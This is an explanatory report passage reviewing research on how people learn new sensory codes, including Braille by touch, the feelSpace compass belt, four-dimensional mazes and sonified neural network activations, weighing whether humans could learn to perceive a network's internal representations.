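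Scans of infants complicate the argument about new inputs. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (2026) compared 475 infants with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas was more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex, which supports higher cognition, than to areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults show the same pattern, while sighted adults show the reverse. This suggests that an early connection persists in blind people but changes with sight, which supports Makin and Krakauer on their first condition. The comparison doesn't establish what the visual areas later compute.

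Both sides of the debate imply that an adult researcher with intact senses who wants to learn a display of network activations would mostly have to rely on what the brain's areas already do. Even if cortex can take on many functions, this flexibility is greatest early in life. The Georgetown result is consistent with this, since the vocoded vibrations engaged areas that were already processing speech.

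### Sighted adults who learned Braille

In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues (2016) found that learning to read Braille by touch engaged an area that normally helps people recognise printed words. Braille's dot patterns are arbitrary and do not resemble printed letters, so Braille looks like a counterexample to the claim that a code must match the brain's existing encoding.

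Twenty-nine sighted adults learned to read Braille by touch over nine months, with exercises of about 20 minutes a day, or about 90 hours in total if they never missed a day. On average they reached 6.2 words a minute, and some could not read a single word. The test words had three to six letters, so the average speed was roughly half a letter a second, whereas Makin and Krakauer give an average of 7.5 characters a second for many blind readers. After the course, touching Braille words activated the visual word form area more than touching meaningless dots did.

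In nine of the learners, magnetic stimulation of this area reduced accuracy on Braille words. The same stimulation at two other sites had no significant effect, but the comparison between sites was inconclusive. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues acknowledge that nine people were too few to show that the effect was specific to the word area.

The code may already have been partly familiar to these learners. Most were Braille teachers, special education students or relatives of blind people, and all but a few already knew Braille by sight. They also checked their exercises visually. Even before the course, their word area responded strongly to Braille on a screen. Afterwards, its activity patterns for seen and felt Braille resembled each other more than either resembled those for ordinary print. Braille dots have the same layout whether seen or felt, so the learners may have matched touch to a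 script their brains could already process.

Makin and Krakauer cite the experiment as evidence of an ability that sighted people already have, despite the paper's title. Blind readers seem to divide the work of reading among brain areas differently. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) finds that people blind from birth recognise individual Braille letters using parietal and lateral occipital areas, not the visual word form area. That area still has a role in processing letter pairs and whole words. A code can therefore match existing machinery at one stage, such as the spelling of words, while other areas identify its signs at an earlier stage.

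### Using a device as a kind of reading

Deroy and Auvray's comparison of the vOICe with reading offers another way to understand the two Georgetown codes. The vOICe would give its users a second route to objects and shapes they already know by other means, as print gives readers a second route to words they already know by ear.

The account leads to predictions that a purely perceptual one doesn't obviously make:

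- People who know the code should cope with new items, while people who have only memorised pairs should not.
- Skilled users should sometimes overlook small errors in a familiar pattern, as readers overlook the swapped letters in "jugde".
- Faced with something complicated or new, users may go back to working it out piece by piece, as beginners do with long words.
- Codes that use links people already make, such as high pitch for high position, should be easier to learn without instruction.

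*Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* (Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, 2025) tested the first and last of these on 60 sighted adults. One group learned the usual vOICe code. A second group learned a swapped version, in which pitch stood for horizontal position and time for height. A third group heard a single tone for each image, assigned without any system. The first two groups were told only that duration and pitch mattered, and had to work out the rest.

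After at most half an hour of learning, participants chose which of five images matched each sound. All three groups beat the 20% expected from guessing on shapes they had practised, but only the two groups with a systematic code did so on new shapes. Deroy and Auvray would predict this result, but the evidence is modest. Across all groups, accuracy averaged 60% on familiar shapes and 30% on new ones, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between groups. Listeners who first worked out whether a sound was new could also have reached about 33% by guessing. The third group's single tones may also have been harder to tell apart, which would have put that group at a disadvantage throughout.

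The results gave less support to the prediction about natural links. People who learned the usual code scored about nine percentage points higher than those who learned the swapped one, but with 20 people in each group this difference was not significant. People could apparently learn either code, at least for simple black-and-white shapes. This is encouraging for anyone designing a display for a network, where few natural links exist.

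The token-based code is the more alphabet-like of the two Georgetown codes because it uses fixed signs for phonemes, which lead to words the learner already knows. But reading normally engages areas that process speech sounds, and learning to read changes activity in superior temporal regions. The token group showed no sign of this. They may have been at the stage of a child who recognises "car" by its overall look, or needed many more hours of practice, as the Braille learners did. A test on untrained words would help distinguish these cases.

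Deroy and Auvray's comparison with learning a conventional set of signs fits the vocoded code less well. This code appears to have given the speech areas roughly the kind of signal they already process, which is closer to hearing through the skin than to learning a script. But its users were still recognising words they had known for years, so Deroy and Auvray's broader claim, that users depend on knowledge they already have, holds for both codes.

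There is no obvious equivalent of the vocoded code for a network's layer. The Georgetown team could copy the timing of a voice because listeners already had brain areas tuned to it, and because the vibration and the voice conveyed the same word. People haven't grown up hearing or seeing any version of a network's activations. A designer could give the activations the rhythm of speech or the layout of a picture, which might make the patterns easier to tell apart, but the learner would still have to find out what each pattern stood for. At best, if a feature corresponded to something like fur or wheels, the learner could connect its pattern to a concept they already knew.

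## A compass belt and four-dimensional mazes

The people who learned speech or Braille through their skin already knew the words. A compass belt is a stricter test, because no human sense is known to detect magnetic north. Peter König, a cognitive scientist at the University of Osnabrück, made the first version in 2004. According to Nautilus, an early wearer named Udo Wächter could, after six weeks, point straight to his home from a town 100 miles away.

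The belt, now called feelSpace, always vibrates on the side facing north. When a wearer facing north turns 90 degrees to the right, the vibration moves from the front to the left side. A later version has 30 small vibrating elements around the waist, an electronic compass and battery packs.

### Reports and measurements after weeks of wear

*Beyond sensory substitution* (Nagel, Carl and colleagues, 2005) reported that people navigated better after six weeks with the belt, and that half of them described a qualitative change in their experience. In a later experiment, nine people wore the belt whenever they were awake for seven weeks, while five others trained without one. Both groups spent about an hour and a half a day on outdoor activities such as hiking and cycling, and paid attention to how they found their way. Two papers describe this experiment. *The experience of new sensorimotor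 contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, Koenig and colleagues, 2014) analysed what people said about it, and *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) added ratings, a navigation test and brain measurements.

Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new perception of space, and none of the controls did. The wearers talked about how places lay in relation to one another, not about sensing a magnetic field, and one wrote in the sixth week that space was "getting wider and deeper". The wearers' ratings of their spatial perception rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale over the seven weeks, while the controls' ratings stayed flat.

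The navigation test did not confirm these reports. Participants walked a winding path of about 20 metres while memorising numbers, and then tried to return to the start. The belt seemed to make both groups slightly worse before training and to help the wearers afterwards, but none of these differences was significant. *Sensory augmentation for a rapid motor task in a multisensory environment* lists this experiment among three in which an added signal brought no benefit despite being relevant and arriving in time. Yet the wearers had come to trust their navigation more, and *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* mentions sighted wearers who felt they would never get lost again.

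König and colleagues suggest that the path was too short, because the inner ear's balance organs still give a reliable sense of direction over 20 metres. The sample was also small, and the earlier belt study had found an improvement on simpler paths. But expectation could explain part of the gap. The controls wore no belt, and the team had chosen highly motivated people who were good at describing their experiences. A third group whose belts vibrated regardless of where north was would have shown how much of the change came from the compass.

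The brain measurements are inconclusive. Activity in several regions changed between the first and last scans, but the change did not differ significantly between wearers and controls. Wearers had more REM sleep on the first night after they started using the belt, which is consistent with learning a new skill, but a second sleep measure changed in the opposite direction to the team's prediction.

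In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) tested more people in a larger space. After six weeks with the belt, 27 wearers explored a virtual town for two and a half hours, as did 26 controls. With their belts on, the wearers pointed to unseen buildings with a median error about 10 degrees smaller than the controls' and reached a destination about 44 seconds faster. These effects are small, and the statistical tests probably overstate their certainty because they treated thousands of trials from only 53 people as independent. The wearers, unlike the controls, had also practised navigation for more than two hours a day during the six weeks.

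The largest difference appeared when the wearers switched off their belts and pointed north from various places in the town. Their median error was 80 degrees smaller than the controls'. However, nobody had told the controls where north was, so they could only guess. The result shows that the wearers remembered the direction of north at each place, possibly by consciously noting where the belt vibrated.

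These studies therefore support the claim that people can learn to use north, but only weakly support the claim that they come to perceive it. Warren, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding locomotion with a vibrotactile belt*, describe a newer belt that guides people by vibration as they walk. It doesn't bear on either claim because it conveys visual information about the surroundings, which makes it a substitution device.

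### A compass that sounds like a waterfall

Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, argue that most devices use more or less arbitrary codes, so users have to reason about the signal. They played the sound of a waterfall through headphones that tracked head direction, so the waterfall always seemed to be to the north. The sound differed between the two ears just as a real distant sound would.

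They then tested whether this signal could change people's sense of how far they had turned:

1. A blindfolded person sat on a motorised chair and indicated the size of several turns without the compass sound.
2. During training, the waterfall moved half as far as it should have, or twice as far. When the chair turned by 180 degrees, for example, the sound suggested a turn of 90 or 360 degrees.
3. The experimenters switched the waterfall off and repeated the first test.

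People who had trained with the reduced movement judged turns to be smaller than before, and those who had trained with the exaggerated movement judged them to be larger. In the second of two experiments, 25 minutes of training was enough to produce this effect. After training with the reduced movement, each additional 90 degrees of real turning added about 37 degrees less to people's estimates than before. Most of the effect remained when people returned for a second session, typically five days later.

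This is better evidence of a perceptual change than the belt wearers' reports, because the compass was off during the test, so people could not follow it. But they might only have learned to attach a different number of degrees to the same feeling of turning. The experiment also recalibrated a sense that people already had, using a kind of sound they already knew how to locate. The waterfall sound worked quickly, as did the vibrations that followed the rhythm of speech, and both were close to what the brain normally handles.

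### Learning a maze with a fourth dimension

Unlike north, a fourth spatial dimension lies outside the space we live in. It adds a direction at right angles to left–right, up–down and forward–back, so a position takes four numbers. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the four squared coordinate differences. A computer can project such a space onto a flat screen, much as a video game does with three dimensions.

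*Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) reported on five adults who played a four-dimensional maze game at home, usually for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The game called the two ends of the extra dimension "hot" and "cold" and marked them on the screen with a red or blue tint. Each maze had four straight corridors joined by three right-angle bends, one to the left or right, one up or down, and one towards hot or cold. At the end, the player had to point back to the hidden start and then saw how many degrees off they were. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

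A player who understood only three dimensions could do much better than that by ignoring the first corridor and pointing to the beginning of the second. If all corridors were equally long, the player would miss the start by exactly 30 degrees. In a simulation with the actual mazes, the average error was 28 degrees, so Aflalo and Graziano required players to beat that figure.

| Player | 4D mazes played | Minutes in 4D mazes | Average error, last ten 4D mazes | Average error, last ten 3D mazes |
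|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five players succeeded, and three of them became about as accurate in four dimensions as in three. Their error dropped quickly over roughly the first 20 mazes, plateaued, then dropped again. Player 5 stopped while still on the plateau.

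### Whether simpler methods would do

The players can't have memorised the mazes, since they rarely saw the same one twice. Aflalo and Graziano also argue that nobody could treat the fourth dimension as a separate quantity, like a smell that gets stronger. Players could only move forward or backward, so they had to turn at each bend, and every turn changed which corridor lay in which direction.

The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that players could solve the task by algebra. The algebra is easy. Suppose a player goes forward 5 cubes, turns left, goes 4, turns up, goes 3, turns towards hot and goes 6. After a left turn, whatever was behind the player is on the left, and the other turns work the same way. The start is therefore 5 cubes to the left, 4 up, 3 towards hot and 6 behind. A player can keep this list without picturing the space.

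The players might not have needed the corridor lengths. The corridors were all three to six cubes long, and someone who remembered the bends but treated every corridor as equally long would miss by only about 12 to 15 degrees on average, depending on how one counts the corner cubes. Three of the four successful players did no better than this. Only player 3's final score clearly suggests that the player took the lengths into account. All four must have learned something about the fourth direction to aim along it, but beating 28 degrees doesn't prove that they could add up a path in four dimensions.

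Earlier experiments, described in Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, also tested knowledge of a route separately from knowledge of the space. People easily learned their way through 18 rooms in a four-dimensional building. Everyone got better with practice at estimating the direction and distance of the first room, but only two people took all the possible rotations into account.

Other experimenters have asked people to judge four-dimensional objects. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, review several of these experiments:

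- Ambinder and colleagues (2009) showed four adults a series of three-dimensional slices through a four-dimensional shape. Without any feedback, the adults' estimates of distances and angles followed the true values, which explained between 29% and 81% of the variation.
- Wang pointed out that length and angle are one- and two-dimensional properties even when the object has four dimensions. In 2014 she therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, while the objects rotated. Their estimates also correlated with the true values.
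- Miwa and colleagues (2018) let 12 people explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, for up to three hours. Eight of them then reached at least 70% of their checkpoints on a navigation task.

Wang's test removes one shortcut but may leave another, because objects with a larger hypervolume often look larger in ordinary views too. Andrew Frank wrote a commentary disputing that the task required a four-dimensional representation, and Wang defended her conclusion.

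He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, tested whether people could tell a rigid object from one that was changing shape. When they could move their heads in virtual reality, five people were right about 90% of the time for hypercubes and 97% for cubes. This difference was not significant, but with only five people a real difference could easily go undetected. The participants were significantly slower with hypercubes. The researchers call this "3 1/2 D perception" because they found no evidence of a full experience of four dimensions.

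Feedback and familiarity seem to matter a great deal. In *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, people tried to tell four-dimensional shapes from their mirror images. When the shapes changed and there was no feedback, they scored close to chance. Feedback raised their scores above chance, and with a single familiar shape they were almost always right even without feedback. They may have simply learned that one shape, so their success might not carry over to others.

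*A case study on human learning of four dimensional objects* found that one experienced observer could learn to judge distances just by watching. Control over the object may therefore matter less here than control over the camera does for beginners with a tactile vision device.

### From four dimensions to hundreds

The belt conveys a single number, the angle between north and the direction the wearer is facing. This number changes predictably whenever the wearer turns, and the wearer can check it against a map, the sun or a familiar street. A network's activations don't change when the learner moves, and the learner usually has nothing comparable to check them against. The belt studies make it plausible that someone could learn to follow one selected feature if its value responded predictably to something they did, such as editing the network's input.

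The mazes are closer to the problem of an embedding, because players had to combine several numbers. But the fourth dimension follows the same rules as the other three, and players received an exact error score for every maze. Under these conditions, some adults learned to find their way after 1.5 to 5.5 hours of play. This is some reason to try displaying three or four directions from a network's activation space, if someone has already worked out which directions are worth showing.

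The evidence from four dimensions gives little reason to expect the same for hundreds. Ogmen and colleagues think people might get beyond four, but the experiments they review stop there. The difficulty also grows much faster than the number of dimensions. Each pair of dimensions allows a separate kind of rotation, so there are 3 kinds in three dimensions, 6 in four and 44,850 in 300. A flat picture leaves out two dimensions of a four-dimensional space and 298 of a 300-dimensional one.

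It would also be harder to tell whether a learner had succeeded. In a maze with four equal corridors, a player who ignores one is 30 degrees off. With 300 equal corridors, each in its own dimension, a player who ignored one would be only about 3 degrees off, and would have to ignore 75 to be 30 degrees off. A person could therefore score well on this test while missing dozens of dimensions, including the one that decides the network's answer.

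## A skin-cancer classifier played as sound

In *Hearing Artificial Intelligence*, Winters, Kalra and Walker (2019) took the 1,024 activations of one layer in a neural network that detects skin cancer and played them to people as non-speech sound, a technique called sonification. They then tested how well the listeners could tell malignant lesions from benign ones. This is one of the few experiments in which people tried to learn a network's internal activity as a signal. It used far more numbers than the compass belt, which gave its wearers one, or the mazes, which gave players four.

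The network classifies photographs taken through a dermoscope, a magnifier that shows structures just below the skin's surface. The 1,024 activations come from its second-to-last layer, so only one step remains before the verdict. When a network chooses between two answers, that step amounts to a single weighted sum:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄ + b

Here a₁ to a₁₀₂₄ are the activations, w the weights and b the constant. A positive s means "malignant" and a negative s means "benign".

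### Three codes for the same layer

The all-units design gave every unit a note. *Phonodermoscopy, a medical device system and method for skin diagnosis* (2022), a patent on the system, describes one way to do this, in which the system labels each unit's contribution as benign or malignant, sorts the contributions by size and plays them in sequence.

The single-score design reduced the layer to one number, on a scale from good to bad, which controlled the whole sound. The patent bases such a score on which side of the decision boundary an image lies and how far from it. The boundary is where s is zero, and the signed distance from it is s divided by a constant.

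The cluster design compared each image with groups of known images. An algorithm called k-means finds the groups:

1. Choose a number of clusters, and pick that many images at random as the first centres.
2. Assign every image to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the images assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

Each centre had its own pitch, and a new image's sound depended on how close the image was to each centre. There were fewer than 20 centres, and the patent gives 9 to 12 as the preferred number. Twelve distances can't uniquely determine 1,024 activations, so many different patterns would sound the same, and these could be far apart. A later code for face-recognition vectors, by contrast, was designed to preserve the distances between inputs.

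### What seven novices could hear

Seven novices listened to alternating blocks of 21 training sounds and 21 test sounds.

| Design | Numbers behind the sound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 | Most accurate |
| Clusters | Fewer than 20 | Became harder with time, but a dermatologist preferred it |
| All units | 1,024 | Least accurate, but the only design with signs of learning |

The easiest sound carried the least information. It conveyed a single number, which a screen could show just as well. Someone who mastered the sound would know only the network's classification and roughly how strongly the output favored it. In the toy network from the beginning of this report, the pictures (0.9, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3) both produce an output of 0.7, so a sound driven by the output would be identical for both, even though unit 3 is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other.

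The all-units sound left listeners the most to discover, and they may have begun to discover it. But seven people are too few to establish a learning curve, and those who start with the lowest scores have the most room to improve. The test was also far shorter than the Braille course, so we can't tell from it how well people could eventually understand this sound. White and colleagues' doubts about 400 unrelated sensations on the skin give some reason for pessimism, since 1,024 notes in no meaningful order are a similar signal.

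It is unclear why the cluster sound became harder. The listeners may have been tired, or may have started with a simple rule that failed on later sounds. The dermatologist already knew the kinds of lesions, which might make it easier to hear which group a lesion resembles. However, the dermatologist's preference is only one person's and does not measure accuracy.

Even if listeners had diagnosed every lesion correctly, that would not have shown that they could predict the network's mistakes. The network's single score gives them almost no information for predicting mistakes, apart from how close the network came to the opposite answer. The cluster sound could in principle reveal a lesion that the network classifies as malignant with high confidence but that is unlike any malignant group in its training data.

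Winters and colleagues advise designers to aim for 10 to 15 dimensions, with 2 to 5 of them prominent. This is a reasonable compromise but not a measured limit of human hearing, because they compared three very different designs and did not vary the number of dimensions within one.

The advice also leaves open which dimensions to keep. K-means finds the differences that best separate groups of images, which the network may not use. If the toy network's pictures varied mainly in brightness, k-means might group them by unit 3, which has no effect on the output. The patent's solution is to multiply each activation by its weight before making the sound. Unit 3 has an output weight of zero, so it would not affect the sound.

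### The clinical study

Several of the same researchers then used the cluster design at a dermatology clinic in Tel Aviv. *Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms* (Walker, Rehg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system caught 86% of malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91% of benign ones (its specificity). The study did not score any listeners, so these figures do not measure how well people can diagnose by ear.

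The original plan was for the doctor to listen, and the phone app had buttons to play the sound. Walker and colleagues write that diagnosis by ear had worked during development, but they made it optional because clinics are noisy and they hoped to improve accuracy. In the clinical study, a second neural network classified the audio files, and software measured the area of each spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. A human expert also inspected the spectrograms and called a lesion malignant if its spectrogram contained frequencies above 3,000 Hz or at least four saw-tooth spikes.

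Some results below are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

| Setting | What was judged | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Photograph | First network | AUC 0.976 |
| Laboratory | Audio file | Second network | AUC 0.931 |
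| Laboratory | Spectrogram | Second network | AUC 0.988 |
| Clinic | Audio file | Second network | AUC 0.819 |
| Clinic | Spectrogram area | Measuring software | AUC 0.808 |
| Clinic | Photograph | First network | Cleared 32 of 35 benign lesions (91%) |
| Clinic | Spectrogram | Person, by eye | Caught 24 of 28 malignant lesions (86%), cleared 69% of benign ones |

The headline figures of 86% and 91% come from different systems. The person looking at spectrograms achieved the 86%, but also raised false alarms on 11 of the 35 benign lesions. The first network achieved the 91%, but missed 4 of the 11 carcinomas. The person caught those 4.

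No simple combination of the two would achieve both figures. If doctors removed every lesion that either one flagged, they would still have the person's 11 false alarms, so specificity could not exceed 69%. If they removed only lesions that both flagged, they would miss the network's four carcinomas and the four other lesions that the person missed, so sensitivity would be at most 20 out of 28, or 71%.

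The clinical sample was small and unusual too. A dermatologist had already judged all 63 lesions suspicious enough for a biopsy. Of the 28 counted as malignant, only two were melanomas and 15 were abnormal moles, which Walker and colleagues put in this group because they may need to be removed. The researchers also seem to have chosen the expert's two rules after measuring the spectrograms from the clinic. If so, they chose and tested the rules on the same lesions, which tends to inflate results.

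It is also doubtful that the sound added anything. The system's designers used saw-tooth waves for images that the first network had classified as malignant, so a person counting the spikes was partly reading that network's classification. In the laboratory, the spectrograms did slightly better than the first network, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The 482 laboratory images came from the database used to build the first network, which may have inflated that network's score.

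A sound made from activations can't contain information about the lesion that the activations lack. A second network might still use the information in the activations better than the first network's final step does. The researchers could have tested whether sound helps by training another network directly on the 1,024 activations, but they report no such comparison.

Bostel Technologies funded the study. Walker, Rehg and the dermatologist Avi Dascalu, who ran the clinical part, held shares in Bostel LLC, and Dascalu was an inventor on a patent for the system. Five of the eight authors were paid consultants, including all three who ran the test with novices. The paper states that the funder had no role in the design or analysis, but these interests are a reason for caution about the headline result, which combines the best figures of two systems.

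The patent makes stronger claims. It reports a sensitivity of 97% for the cluster sound, compared with 83% for the classifier alone. It also argues that hearing has an advantage because the ear converts a signal in about 1 millisecond and the eye in about 50, but faster conversion doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate.

*Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis* (Dascalu, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the system in which the sound was no longer meant for people. This version merged a network that processes the photograph with one that processes the sound, and gave the user only a verdict of malignant or benign. It reached an AUC of 0.911 on dermoscope images and 0.821 on smartphone photographs. The dermoscope therefore helped, but these results don't show whether the sound did, because the system used sound in both cases.

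### The case for explaining AI through sound

*Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) argues that sound could explain the decisions of many kinds of AI system. Surgeons and drivers can listen without looking away from what they are doing, and people with poor sight can use sound too. Sound also unfolds over time, which suits decisions about speech or a stream of sensor readings. The usual alternative, a saliency map, highlights the parts of an input that influenced the network's answer. This works more naturally on a photograph than on bank transactions or signals from several medical sensors.

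These are good reasons to use sound for alerts, or together with a screen. Schuller and colleagues go further, claiming that people can understand large amounts of information better by ear than by eye. They offer no experiment to support this, and the melanoma listeners did worst with the sound that carried the most information. They acknowledge that no benchmark existed for comparing sound with visual explanations, and propose testing sound against both pictures and text. They also want to measure the mental model that users form of an AI system, which is more relevant to interpretability than a diagnostic score.

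Much of the proposal concerns networks that process sound. Such a system could isolate and play back the part of a recording that mattered, or play a similar example from the training data. This is much easier to understand than the melanoma sounds because the listener hears a voice or a noise and doesn't have to learn a code.

*Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) examines which parts of a recording matter to networks trained on 30,000 recordings of spoken digits. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, the method divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1, the two units below it get 0.6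 and 0.2. This continues until every part of the input has a relevance score.

The scores suggested that a network classifying speakers as male or female relied on the basic pitch of the voice and its overtones. Becker and colleagues tested this by rescaling the frequencies of each recording to roughly match those of the other sex. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%, so the network chose the wrong sex about four times out of five. The melanoma studies lacked this kind of test, in which researchers use an explanation to predict how the network will behave when its input changes.

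In a user study added to a 2023 version of the paper, people found audible explanations easier to interpret than visual ones. This supports Schuller and colleagues' case for networks that process speech, but it provides little evidence about networks that process photographs, because their activations have no natural sound. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that many explanations remain visual or numerical even for audio networks.

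### Later tests with listeners

Later user studies have not repeated the melanoma test on a larger scale. *Hearing the Robot's Mind* (2024) made the internal state of a chocolate-offering robot audible, and people rated the interaction in a video survey and two live experiments. The live participants also tried the robot without sound. These ratings can show whether people like the sound, but not whether they can tell what the robot is about to do. A light or a short text might have worked just as well.

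In *Sensory Representation of Neural Networks Using Sound and Color*, Lopo Da Silva, Lori and Machado (2025) turned the output of a network that outlines brain tumours into music. Bright regions become major scales, and strong anomalies become tritones, a dissonant interval. The researchers expect experienced users to learn the music, but they did not test it on listeners. The music conveys the finished outline of the tumour, so even a skilled listener would not learn how the network produced it.

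People have done better with medical signals whose meaning doctors already understand. In *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, 44 medical students listened to heart recordings whose sound conveyed the height of one segment of the heartbeat, a standard sign of a heart attack. They told abnormal signals from normal ones perfectly and judged severity with high accuracy. In *Auditory Discrimination of Parametrically Sonified EEG Signals in Alzheimer's Disease*, listeners with no experience of reading brain recordings distinguished patients from healthy people with 76% accuracy. The designers of both systems knew which properties of the signal to make audible, which no one designing a display for a network's hidden layer knows.

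A sonified layer would also have to compete with pictures, which do not always help either. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that they sometimes improved people's performance but often had no effect or even worsened it. The results depended strongly on the AI system's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanation method. If the same is true of sound, changing an explanation's format may matter less than its designers hope.

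## Face-recognition vectors turned into speech-like sounds

In 2020 Andrew Port, Chelhwon Kim and Mitesh Patel set out to let people receive arbitrary input from neural networks by ear. They started with a face-recognition network that represents each photograph as an embedding of 128 numbers. A second network turns those numbers into one second of speech-like sound. They wanted similar faces to sound similar, which the melanoma cluster sound did not guarantee.

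### From a photograph to a second of sound

Nobody can usually say what any single one of the 128 numbers stands for, but the distances between embeddings do mean something, because a face recogniser places similar-looking faces close together. A sound that preserved these distances would therefore preserve part of what the network has learned. A month later the same three researchers published a version that uses musical notes. Kim, Port and Patel (2020), in *Face-to-Music Translation*, describe the procedure:

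1. A trained face recogniser, which stays fixed from then on, turns a photograph into an embedding.
2. A generator network turns the embedding into a sound wave.
3. A discriminator network receives real recordings mixed with generated sounds and learns to tell them apart. The generator learns to produce sounds that the discriminator classifies as real, so its output comes to resemble the recordings.
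4. For each pair of faces in a batch, the training program compares the distance between the two embeddings with the distance between the two sounds, and penalises the generator for any mismatch.

The first three steps would give every face a realistic sound but wouldn't make similar faces sound similar. The penalty in the fourth step does that. Kim and colleagues define it as

L = (1/Z) Σ | (dᵢⱼ − μ_d)/σ_d − (sᵢⱼ − μ_s)/σ_s |

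where dᵢⱼ is the distance between faces i and j, sᵢⱼ is the distance between their sounds, and the sum runs over all Z pairs. The μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the distances in each dataset. They put both kinds of distance on a common scale, which is necessary because two faces might be 1 apart and their sounds 200 apart.

Suppose faces A and B look alike and C looks different from both. Let the average distance between faces be 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average distance between sounds be 200, with a standard deviation of 40. The table gives each distance with its scaled value in brackets.

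| Pair | Faces | Sounds, first generator | Sounds, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 (−3) | 80 (−3) | 160 (−1) |
| A and C | 1.2 (1) | 240 (1) | 200 (0) |
| B and C | 1.2 (1) | 240 (1) | 200 (0) |

The distances between the first generator's sounds have exactly the same proportions as the distances between the faces, so its loss is zero. The second generator makes A and B sound too different from each other and too similar to C. Its scaled distances are off by 2, 1 and 1, so its loss is 4/3, or about 1.33. Training would move the sounds of A and B closer together and the sound of C further from both.

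Many different mappings from faces to sounds give the same loss. If the first generator swapped the sounds of A and B, all three distances would stay the same and the loss would still be zero. More generally, rotating or mirroring the whole arrangement doesn't change the loss. Two generators trained separately could therefore both preserve the distances perfectly and still give the same face different sounds, and someone who had learned one code would have to learn the other from scratch.

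### The test with listeners

Port, Kim and Patel built two distance-preserving versions. One measured the distance between sounds with Euclidean distance, and the other used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the spectrum of a sound on a scale modelled on human pitch perception. In both versions, the distances between sounds had a correlation of 0.993 with the distances between faces, compared with 0.09 in a baseline that did not preserve distances.

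In the human test, people matched eight sounds to three faces, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The analysis covered 21 people in groups of nine, six and six. Listeners scored 66.7% with each of the distance-preserving versions and 56.7% with the baseline.

All three groups did much better than guessing, so people can hear differences between these sounds and connect them with faces. But the test is only weak evidence that preserving distances helped. The difference of ten percentage points amounts to less than one of each person's eight answers. If all the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in the baseline's favour to about 25 points against it. The real uncertainty is larger, because one listener's eight answers are not independent. Kucinkas and colleagues found that a similar gap between two image codes was not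 significant even with 20 people per group.

The baseline's sounds preserved almost nothing of how the faces were arranged, yet its listeners did nearly as well. With only three faces to choose from, a listener just needs sounds that are easy to tell apart, and it doesn't matter which of them are close together. Distances between sounds would matter for faces the listener had never heard, because someone who knows the sound of face A could infer that a slightly different sound belongs to a face resembling A.

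The tests were also easier than a random sample would have been, because the researchers discarded about 68% of the tests they generated as inseparable. This was a sensible way to avoid impossible questions, but it means the 66.7% score covers only the more favourable third of cases. If listeners could only have guessed on the discarded tests, their overall score would have been about 44%.

Nobody in the experiment had extended training, so the scores describe a first encounter with the code. By contrast, the people who learned to use the dental chair or read Braille by touch practised for dozens of hours. It is unknown whether practice would raise the scores or help more with one version than another.

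### Distances measured by a computer

The near-perfect correlation of 0.993 is between two sets of computed distances, so it doesn't show that sounds which are far apart by this measure also sound far apart to a person. Speech-like sounds have the advantage that listeners have practised telling them apart all their lives. In the Georgetown experiment, however, preserving the similarities between words was not enough to engage the brain's speech areas.

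Research on retinal implants gives a reason to check such measures with people. Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, studied a network that converts images into patterns of stimulation for an implant. Earlier work had tuned this network with a simulated user that tended to choose whichever of two pictures had the smaller pixel-by-pixel error. Schoinas and colleagues instead asked 17 sighted students to compare two simulations of what an implant user might see and pick the one that looked more like a given target, such as the number eight. The students agreed with the simulated user in only about half of the trials, which is the rate expected by chance.

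Some of this disagreement is expected because the procedure deliberately chose comparisons whose outcome was uncertain. The students' choices were still useful for tuning. In the main experiment, 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned pictures to those from two other methods. Designers of face sounds could similarly ask listeners which two of three sounds are most alike and train the generator on the answers.

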